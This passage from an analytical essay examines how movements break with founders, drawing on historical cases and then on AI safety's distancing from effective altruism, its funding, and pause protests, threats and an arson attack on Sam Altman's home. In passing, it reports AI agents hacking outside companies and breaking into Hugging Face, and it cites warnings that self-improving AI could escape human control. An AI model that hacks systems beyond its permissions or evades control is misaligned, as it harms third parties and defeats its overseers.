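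"Early" can also mean soon after the trouble starts. The Women's March took 16 months from the first calls for resignations to the three departures, and its known losses fell within that period, which fits the claim. But ILGA acted within about eight months of the first press reports and still lost its status for 17 years. XR's German branch acted almost immediately, but no figures show whether its speed helped.

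The organisation's dependence on the people it removed explains the damage better than timing does. The ACLU did not need Flynn for its money or legal work, but Mattachine lost the people who had designed it, and the CIO lost whole unions and their dues. If this is right, a break may be most damaging for a young organisation, because its founders still do most of the work. However, an explanation that fits six cases is easy to find after the event, and this one needs testing on others.

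#### Do breaks under pressure satisfy the accusers?

ILGA provides the best evidence that expelling members doesn't by itself win a movement acceptance. It expelled three groups, as the United States had asked, but the United States sought its suspension anyway. The Council reached different decisions in 2002 and 2011, although the expulsions had happened long before both votes. The governments on the Council, or their views on gay rights, had probably changed more than ILGA had.

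Two of the ACLU's lawyers met Dies in October 1939, and he then said publicly that the ACLU was not a communist front. The ACLU had thus satisfied its most dangerous accuser four months before the resolution, without expelling anyone. The purge pleased newspapers, but not the FBI or the American Legion.

The difference seems to depend on what the accusers object to. Some object only to the tie, and a break can win them over, as when the *New York Times* came round to the ACLU and the AFL eventually merged with the CIO. Others oppose the cause and use the tie as a convenient argument. Syria and Malaysia voted against ILGA before the press had reported NAMBLA's membership, so expelling members was unlikely to change their votes. In 1962 the American Legion complained about the ACLU's opposition to HUAC and loyalty oaths, which the ACLU could not have given up without abandoning its purpose.

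Opponents can also prolong an accusation by asking for proof that an organisation cannot safely give. This suggests that a group facing outside pressure should find out what evidence its accusers would accept before it expels anyone, although the accusers may not keep their word.

#### Do breaks remove the most committed organisers?

The CIO fits this claim best. Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin argue that communists and their allies won workers' trust through years of organising before the CIO existed, not by infiltrating it. But the CIO's new electrical union recruited 300,000 members in three years, so it evidently had capable organisers too. Mattachine lost its founders and also Brissette, who was perhaps its most effective recruiter.

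The evidence from the other cases is weaker. Baldwin, who led the purge at the ACLU, was as committed as anyone there, and several people who voted for Flynn, including Kenyon, stayed. Perez stayed with the Women's March. There is no sign that NAMBLA did much of ILGA's work. More accurately, a break removes *some* committed organisers, including a few who were never its target. Ward and Brissette both left without anyone expelling them.

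People and groups that an organisation cuts off can still help its cause. Hallam and Sarsour took their skills to new groups, and UE still represented electrical workers. Flynn, however, put her energy into the Communist Party instead of another civil liberties group.

### What six chosen cases cannot settle

These cases are famous because the breaks were bitter. Few historians will write about a founder who agrees to leave quietly if the controversy then ends, so the well-known cases can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 organisations break with their founders and the break ends the controversy in 70 cases. If historians write about one in ten of those successes and six in ten of the 30 failures, they will describe 7 successes and 18 failures. Nearly three-quarters of the well-known breaks will then be failures, although most breaks succeeded.

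The evidence may also be biased in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. An organisation that collapses after a break may leave no archive, whereas the ACLU's records fill hundreds of reels of microfilm.

Even six cases drawn at random would be weak evidence about breaks in general. If a claim held in four of them, the true share among all breaks could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent. The first three cases are also not independent. They all concern communists in the United States between 1940 and 1953, and two involve the same congressional committee, so they may reflect American anti-communism more than the effects of breaking with founders.

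The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of organisations that faced similar pressure and kept their founders. Neuborne compares the ACLU with one such organisation, which did worse. But communists were influencing that organisation's policy, and Flynn's critics never showed that she had influenced the ACLU's. Without more such comparisons, it is impossible to tell whether Mattachine would have shrunk under Hay, or whether ILGA would have lost its status for even longer if it had kept NAMBLA.

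The six cases are also limited as evidence about losing funding. Only the CIO clearly gave up a large source of income, and it could recover part of it by recruiting some of the lost members into a new dues-paying union. None of the six depended on grants from its founders, and an organisation that does could not recover the money this way.

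## How AI safety groups have separated from effective altruism

AI safety differs from the six movements in the last section because its founders still fund much of its work. Since FTX collapsed in 2022, people and organisations have distanced themselves from effective altruism one at a time. Nobody has expelled effective altruists from the field through a hearing like Flynn's or a vote like ILGA's.

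### Labels, names and denials

The most common form of distancing is also the hardest to assign a date to. Many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and AI safety groups are displacing EA groups on some university campuses. *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile article in Pirate Wires, also notes the change and attributes it to Bankman-Fried's downfall and other scandals.

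Scandal explains only part of the separation. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes AI safety as becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes, which many people join because they worry about AI and not because of EA. Newcomers who never called themselves effective altruists could lower the share of AI safety workers who do, even if nobody left EA. Olvera adds that many people working on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls would rather avoid the name "AI safety" as well.

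EA institutions have also distanced themselves somewhat from AI safety. When Zachary Robinson became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), he wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety". In 2025, however, 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice charity, decided to concentrate on AI. CEA replied that 80,000 Hours was putting EA principles into practice, even if the two organisations might disagree on details.

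On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its communications director, gives several reasons for the change. For most of its history the organisation had worked for Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. By 2025 it was also advising other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" referred partly to its habit of publishing notes from almost every conversation with an expert, which had become impractical as the organisation grew.

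EA is not among these reasons, and the phrase "effective altruism" appears neither there nor in the chief executive's announcement. The old name had not mentioned EA either, so the change dropped no label, though a sceptic might suspect an unstated motive because the funder was "inescapably associated with" EA, according to the Vox article *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). The official explanation also fits the figures. Coefficient Giving (2025) directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. It still chooses causes by EA's usual test of whether they are important, neglected and tractable, so if the renaming was an attempt to leave EA, it was only a partial one.

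Anthropic's leaders have been more direct. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects several of their denials. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of EA in a 2025 *Wired* interview, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

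These denials are about identity, whereas critics mostly point to connections. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The denials may be sincere, but they do not disprove these connections.

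Other people have set up new organisations. On 28 July 2026, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, which described them as independent. Wang (2026) disputes this description in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

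### Is EA a legacy movement?

Some people in AI safety regard EA as a legacy movement that pointed them to the right problem but has now served its purpose. They need political allies and experienced recruits, who are easier to win over if AI safety isn't tied to a niche philosophy. Others want EA to return to working on malaria, farm animals and effective giving.

In 2025 William MacAskill rejected both positions and argued that EA should take on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. This would include problems that AI safety groups mostly leave alone, such as whether AI systems can be harmed, how a small group might use AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He suggested that about 30 per cent of EA's teaching material should cover causes beyond the established ones, and that perhaps 15 per cent of its people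 should work on them at first.

His main reason is that hardly anyone trains people for the other problems, while technical AI safety already has fellowships and very high salaries. He also thinks these other problems suit people who will follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion.

MacAskill says that after FTX, leading effective altruists began asking what was good for EA's brand, which mainly made discussion duller and led more people to believe EA was finished. He thinks EA will be controversial whatever it does, so further controversy will harm it less.

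That last step works for audiences that have already made up their minds about EA, but less well for a legislator who might first hear of it through a scandal. Legislators are the people policy groups want to reach, so these groups could be right to avoid EA's name even if MacAskill is right about how EA should behave.

Some effective altruists worry more about the people who leave. An organisation may take on respectable, low-stakes work to gain influence, hire staff who care mainly about that work, and never return to the risks it was founded to reduce. People who disparage EA in public may also harm themselves, because anyone who looks can trace their ideas back to it. The video experiment on collective blame gives this some support, since a harsh speech by a group member was followed by more blame for the whole group.

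It is probably too early to call effective altruism a dying movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with the Centre's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in a year, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. The figure covers only those programmes, though, and the movement could be gaining students while losing established AI researchers.

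### The September 2026 campaign

Conservatives had attacked EA over AI before the federal government joined them in September 2026. In December 2025, Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* compared effective altruists to hippies who wanted America to scrap its nuclear weapons.

The separation began after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the heads of leading AI companies then called for slower development. Opponents soon pointed to the influence of effective altruism (EA). *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) accepts that Coxon's fear was sincere but argues that a network of effective altruists helped stage his announcement.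 *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and likens its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.

The Trump administration has cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026). The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, said EA-linked organisations were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

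The following week a memo about EA circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained it and report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families", a jibe at research on animal welfare. The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the EA network and called their ties "The Anthropic knot". It also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect Dario Amodei to any of them.

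EA was a convenient target because 70 per cent of its members leaned left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. She describes the attack on EA as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". If the real objection is to regulation, Anthropic could not have met it by separating more fully from EA. Its leaders' denials were on record before the memo, but the memo's author named those leaders anyway. Similarly, some governments opposed ILGA regardless of what it did about NAMBLA.

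How much the campaign harmed EA is uncertain. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a discussion on EA's online forum, one participant used Wikipedia page views to argue that the episode had drawn less interest than the OpenAI board crisis and far less than FTX. Another doubted that people angry with EA would look it up on Wikipedia. The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public about AI. Forlini observes that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began, although news of AI agents hacking outside companies could alone explain this.

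### Critics within AI safety

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the magazine *AI Frontiers* published criticism from the opposite direction. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that EA is now too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The magazine has also published an article in which Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

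A day before Williams's article appeared, Hendrycks's organisation released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's supporting charges that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, a record for a public offering.

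The statement ends by rejecting an attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good", which many readers will take as a reference to effective altruism (EA), though the statement does not mention it. One signatory, Émile Torres, had already linked Anthropic to EA in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), which calls the company "basically an EA organization". Other signatories may have no view of EA.

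When the Center separated itself from Anthropic, it gained an unusual mix of signatories. They included the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Phil Aroneanu, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and now runs a group called Irreplaceable, also signed. Such signatories give opponents less of an EA past to uncover. The mix may also protect the Center from being grouped with the pause activists, since Verdon and PauseAI are hard to put in one category.

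EA's two sets of critics want incompatible things. Trump's allies accuse it of trying to hold AI back, while Williams thinks it is too entangled with the AI companies to stop them. When Dario Amodei promotes the benefits of AI, he may reassure officials in Washington, but he also gives Williams more evidence. EA institutions could act on Williams's complaint, for example by selling shares in AI companies, but they could satisfy Trump's allies only by dropping their support for regulation.

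### How EA's representatives replied

In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson saw the attention as a chance to open up and explain EA. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he said. He repeated that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", because global health has received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

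Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essay about a drowning child helped to inspire EA, was more combative. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he calls the attacks bad faith. He contrasts the 340,000 lives that donors are expected to save through the charity evaluator GiveWell with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also defends the warnings about AI, citing the recent hacks by AI agents, but says he is not an "AI doomer". Olvera similarly describes those who think AI is more than 50 per cent likely to wipe out humanity as a loud minority. She also observes that much of EA kept quiet during the attacks.

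The founders are distancing themselves too, Robinson from AI safety as a whole and Olvera from its most alarmed wing. Their insistence on EA's variety may not achieve much. In the experiment on collective blame, a question about double standards worked better than a talk about diversity. EA's defenders could ask such a question about Bankman-Fried and the charities he admired.

### Do opponents accept the separation?

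Opponents have mostly ignored it, and even neutral reporters still mention the connection.

| Who separated | What they did | How others described them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Took a new name in November 2025 | Scribner called it "EA-linked" in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's leaders | Denied that they identify with EA | The White House memo named the Amodeis as builders of the EA network |
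| Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | Worked as independent nonprofits | Wang tied both to EA through careers and donors |
| Individual effective altruists | Stopped using the name | The writer in Pirate Wires criticised them as effective altruists anyway |

In the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, Wang accepts that Guidelight and Encode are separate from the AI companies but argues that they belong to EA. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on EA's forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at the grant-making group Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. This is good evidence of a personal connection. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed with FTX in 2022, before Hedley became a director.

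The evidence tying Hedley's colleague Steven Adler to EA is weaker. He once worked for an institute whose founder is, according to Wang, an effective altruist, and he donated to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group backed mainly by Anthropic. A reporter could use links this indirect to connect almost anyone in a small field to EA. Shared careers also don't establish that EA institutions planned the letter, which 1,300 people chose to sign.

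Guidelight could have avoided the charge only by finding different leaders, because Hedley cannot undo a speech from 2016. Any AI safety group that wants experienced staff faces the same problem, since many of the experienced people available come from EA.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it records only people who mentioned the tie to EA, and most of them were looking for one. An article that discusses Guidelight without mentioning EA would be evidence that distancing works, but nobody collects such articles. A fairer test would compare how often the press mentioned EA when writing about Open Philanthropy in the year before the renaming and about Coefficient Giving in the year after. The result might also change with time. Reporters still have to explain that Coefficient Giving used to be Open Philanthropy, which repeats the old association, but they may stop in a few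 years.

### Who still pays

Opponents have a stronger case when they point to funding. Coefficient Giving has been the main funder of AI safety and dates its support to 2015. Redwood Research is one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Citing the Forecasting Research Institute's disclosures, Wang notes that the institute, which Hedley advises, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

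The new donors have probably changed this very little. Outside donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice by the time of the renaming, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of it went to global health. If "most" means at least half, all other causes, including AI safety, received no more than about $150 million over two years. The two largest funds open to several donors are for lead poisoning and economic growth. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors, reports that nearly all of Open Philanthropy's own funding came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

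Critics have seized on effective altruist funders' financial link to Anthropic. Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares that rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argues that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot judge Anthropic fairly because the organisations that fund METR depend on those shares. A funder with such a stake does have a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. But Bass also says that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll", which does not follow, since a shareholder's grant is not a payment from the company. Nor does effective altruist funding guarantee that a group will treat Anthropic favourably. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety general support in 2022 and 2023, and the Center later organised a statement against the company.

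There is less evidence about staff backgrounds than about funding. A grant database records who paid for a job, but not whether the person hired came through an EA student group or a computer science degree. Olvera's impression that many newcomers have no EA background is plausible for junior staff. The organisations' leaders are older, and more of them probably started in EA.

AI safety groups may soon get more money from elsewhere. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has now done so. The figure is a projection, and only a fraction of the money would go to AI safety. But a group that now relies on grants from Coefficient Giving, EA's largest funder, could turn to newly rich AI employees instead. It would then depend more on the industry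 it is supposed to scrutinise, and some of its new donors would be effective altruists anyway.

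## Pause activists, civil disobedience and violence in the AI safety movement

A mainstream AI safety group can disown protesters without losing much, but it may struggle to get outsiders to notice the difference. The protest groups have similar names and a shared past, and a legislator may not know which one wants a treaty and which one blocks doors.

### Demands and tactics

Ranking these groups by what they demand gives a different order from ranking them by what they do.

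| Group or person | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Government action on the risk that AI will cause human extinction | Lobbying and advertising |
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause development of the most advanced general AI | Lawful marches and letters to politicians |
| Elliot Callender, a hunger striker | That Anthropic stop developing AI and put most of its money into lobbying for a treaty | Refusing food outside the company's headquarters |
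| StopAI | An end to the development of artificial general intelligence | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
| Lone attackers | Often unclear | Violence |

ControlAI is an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. Transformer recalls that ControlAI hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and considers the group's main achievement to be a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the British Parliament. PauseAI also wants to look respectable. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes (2026) use a scheme by the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs citizens, reformers, organisers and rebels. They place ControlAI among the reformers and PauseAI, of which Fournes is chief executive, among the organisers. They concede that most readers would probably call PauseAI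 a rebel group because it holds protests, but they see its protests as a way to show officials how many people care.

PauseAI is therefore radical in its demand and moderate in its tactics. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a group of this kind had no reliable effect on support for a more moderate one, though a radical demand could reduce support for the group itself. If the same holds for AI, PauseAI neither raises nor lowers support for mainstream groups. Its demand may also seem radical only within AI safety. An organiser at PauseAI US told Transformer that most Americans like the idea of a pause.

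StopAI's blockades are closer to the radical tactics that did help moderates in the experiments. Those tactics helped only slightly, and in the Austrian experiment only when the moderates criticised them. PauseAI could be the moderate group that gains, and it has tried to make clear how it differs from StopAI.

### Threats at OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had warned the police that StopAI co-founder Sam Kirchner was threatening to kill people at the company's offices. StopAI said that one of its senior members had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had alerted the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US responded that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded".

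The Transformer article that quoted this statement also mentioned that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man StopAI had named. The statement and the article can both be right if the protest came before StopAI existed, but few readers will work out the dates. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, described the split more bluntly, telling Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out."

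On 10 April 2026 someone tried to set fire to the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and other crimes. They say he also threatened OpenAI's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

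Both protest groups condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member, but he had posted in both groups' online forums. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. On StopAI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. These ties are very weak, since anyone can join an open forum, but they were enough for *Fortune* to describe the two organisations in its headline as "facing questions after the attack".

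Goldman quotes two outside observers who disagree about how much the groups are to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks that ignoring such groups' concerns can push people at the margins towards extremes. Similarly, Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". A single case, in which the defendant's lawyer says he was psychotic, is not enough to show whether protest groups make violence more or less likely.

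Weiss-Blatt's criticism is difficult to answer by disavowing StopAI, because it concerns what the groups believe about AI. It also applies to mainstream organisations. The Center for AI Safety has never blockaded a building, but in 2023 it organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

StopAI had itself broken with its founders. After the attack on Altman's home, it announced that it had removed both Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter in 2025, and that its present leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. Goldman's article still covered Kirchner's alleged threats and disappearance at length, as well as Reichstadter's arrests. Reichstadter also kept protesting. Futurism reports that in March 2026 he joined the Stop the AI Race march from Anthropic's headquarters to those of OpenAI and xAI. StopAI took part too, so a passer-by would have had no reason to think that the two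 had separated.

Mainstream groups have also distanced themselves from talk of violence. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, but quickly parted with him. According to Transformer, this followed the revelation that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. Yet in November 2026 the Center accepted the signatures of PauseAI's and ControlAI's leaders on its statement against Anthropic. It evidently objected more to Sherman's remark about violence than to the demand for a pause.

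Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that AI safety insiders rebuked the attack on Altman's home, while some people with no connection to the field celebrated it. The article suggests that the field had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. On this view, mainstream groups cannot protect themselves by avoiding the public, because some of the angriest people were never in the movement and will not notice its disapproval.

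### A jail sentence, arrests and a hunger strike

Civil disobedience became more common in 2026. In August Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old StopAI activist, reported to serve 14 days in jail for helping to block the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) and several other reports called her the first. She may have been the first person sentenced to jail for it, but Reichstadter had been in San Francisco's county jail the previous December, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) quotes her appeal to the leaders of AI companies in its headline.

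Kaufmyn argued in defence that the danger of superhuman AI justified the blockade, but the jury was not persuaded, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). The verdict is weak evidence about public opinion, because jurors who shared the fear of AI could still have voted to convict if they thought it did not excuse breaking the law.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The week before, police had removed some 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). AI researchers were among those protesting on 19 November, according to Katsuyama (2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Their presence makes it harder to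 separate the image of the sober expert from that of the activist.

Four days later Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the same building. He wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. He also wants the company to stop training AI altogether and to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. He is asking more of a single company than PauseAI does, since PauseAI's proposed treaty would bind everyone. Several people joined him for what Davis calls a Thanksgiving "non-meal". He was on his tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

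Callender says it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and he has named OpenAI as his next target (Ferreira (2026), *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) describes an earlier protest, in September 2025, in which three men fasted against AI development. Reichstadter lasted 30 days outside Anthropic, but the company went on building AI.

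A commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion on EA's online forum, argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by drawing attention. The commenter ruled out coercion and predicted that only people already close to EA would notice. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, since local newspapers and general technology sites have covered both strikes, but it is unclear whether the coverage changed any reader's mind.

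The protest experiments offer little guidance on hunger strikes, because a hunger striker mainly endangers himself. Taking that risk also signals sincerity, which could matter in a movement whose members warn that everyone may die but respond by writing policy papers. Pho sees a gap between advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. But some observers will see a fast as a sign of instability. The commenter on EA's forum thought Reichstadter's was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest.

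### Why many in AI safety keep their distance

Much of the argument about whether to support PauseAI has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post there, defines "radicals" as people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI development, with PauseAI as an example, and "moderates" as people who look for cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt. The post recommends moderate work partly for its effect on one's thinking, because company staff care about technical details and anyone who wants to persuade them has to learn them.

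Readers objected that people who befriend company staff may find it harder to believe that the companies are doing harm. They also argued that the two labels mix up beliefs with methods, since someone can hold extreme beliefs about the danger and still choose a moderate strategy. Others disliked the word "radical" because it implies that the people it describes have overestimated the risk.

The most common reason for avoiding protesters is to protect credibility. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks that a popular campaign "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Leicht is predicting assimilation. Others worry that when a group that has publicly backed a pause later asks a legislator only for reporting rules, an opponent can say that it really wants to give up America's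 technological lead.

Some critics object to particular claims by PauseAI. Its website once proposed requiring government approval to train any model above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A critic on LessWrong replied that he could train a model that small himself. Defenders said that the page was probably out of date and that protests do not fail because of a weak paragraph on a website. They may be right about the public, but a technical adviser to a legislator would likely notice the paragraph.

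The image of activism puts others off. One LessWrong writer agreed with PauseAI's goal and liked the members he had met, but thought its slogans and pickets reminded people of activists who block roads and damage works of art. Another supporter admitted feeling silly when defending PauseAI, because street protest lacks the prestige of research and policy reports. These accounts concern status within a profession and are little evidence of how voters react. Elmore complains in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea of a pause.

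A larger movement might also change its purpose. Leicht fears that it would end up promoting misguided proposals. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction risk than about other grievances with AI. The volunteer's chapter steers its meetings with politicians back to extinction risk, but a national movement would be harder to keep focused on it.

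### Why others want a protest movement

PauseAI's main argument is that officials need voters' support before they act. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes report that MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position at the event but asked for more public support. They conclude that lobbyists can persuade a politician in private and still get nothing, because no constituent has asked for the policy.

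Volunteers' experience gives this some support. One Australian recalls a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, a single letter from a volunteer led to the offer of a meeting. But these stories support ordinary letter-writing rather than civil disobedience, and PauseAI's own members told them while appealing for money.

A separate argument is that radicals widen the range of policies that moderates can propose without sounding extreme. Its supporters often cite California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits. AI safety groups had kept the bill fairly modest, but leading AI companies opposed it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Supporters of the argument reason that if modest proposals meet this much resistance, modesty gains nothing, and a visible demand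 for a pause might make the next such bill look like a compromise. However, the veto shows that moderation was not enough, not that a louder radical flank would have saved the bill.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer a more direct precedent in Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads. The group was unpopular and declared that its direct action had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won changes in policy. Rogers added that violence can instead tarnish a whole movement. AI is already prominent in the news, so protesters have less room to raise its profile than Insulate Britain had with insulation.

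Some radicals think moderates are the ones doing harm. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen imagines a group of treasure hunters in a collapsing cave. Some want to retreat and others want to keep digging, while the moderates suggest helmets. When a large rock falls, everyone might agree to leave, but the moderates instead persuade the diggers to put on helmets. In bargaining terms, officials frightened by the radicals give the moderates a small concession, and the pressure for a large one disappears. Haines would have counted the helmets as a positive flank effect. Whether they are a gain depends on how likely the cave is to collapse, which is what moderates and radicals in AI safety disagree about.

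PauseAI's position on radicals is awkward but consistent, since a moderate group can benefit from a radical flank without cooperating with it. Da Rui and Fournes list the groups that a movement needs, including activists who stretch the limits of acceptable debate. They also promise never to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence, and to disown such people quickly and publicly.

PauseAI has trouble separating itself even from PauseAI US, a distinct organisation that shares its name. Da Rui and Fournes say at the start of their appeal that they are not writing about PauseAI US. One reader replied that each group's reputation will affect the other's whatever their legal status, and that no disclaimer would prevent this while they share a name.

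### Who pays for pause advocacy

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, for work in more than 15 countries. Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient Giving is about 60 times as large. In a reply to readers, Fournes says ControlAI's operating budget is roughly ten times PauseAI's. When PauseAI appealed for donations in mid-2026, it had money to last until October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned.

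PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter called for a pause and inspired the group's name. Other AI safety funders have been less supportive. Elmore says Open Philanthropy declined in 2023 to explore a pause as a policy or a subject for advocacy, and gave her "nonsensical reasons". She now believes it was serving Anthropic's interests. PauseAI US had won several smaller grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but received nothing in the fund's main grant round in 2024.

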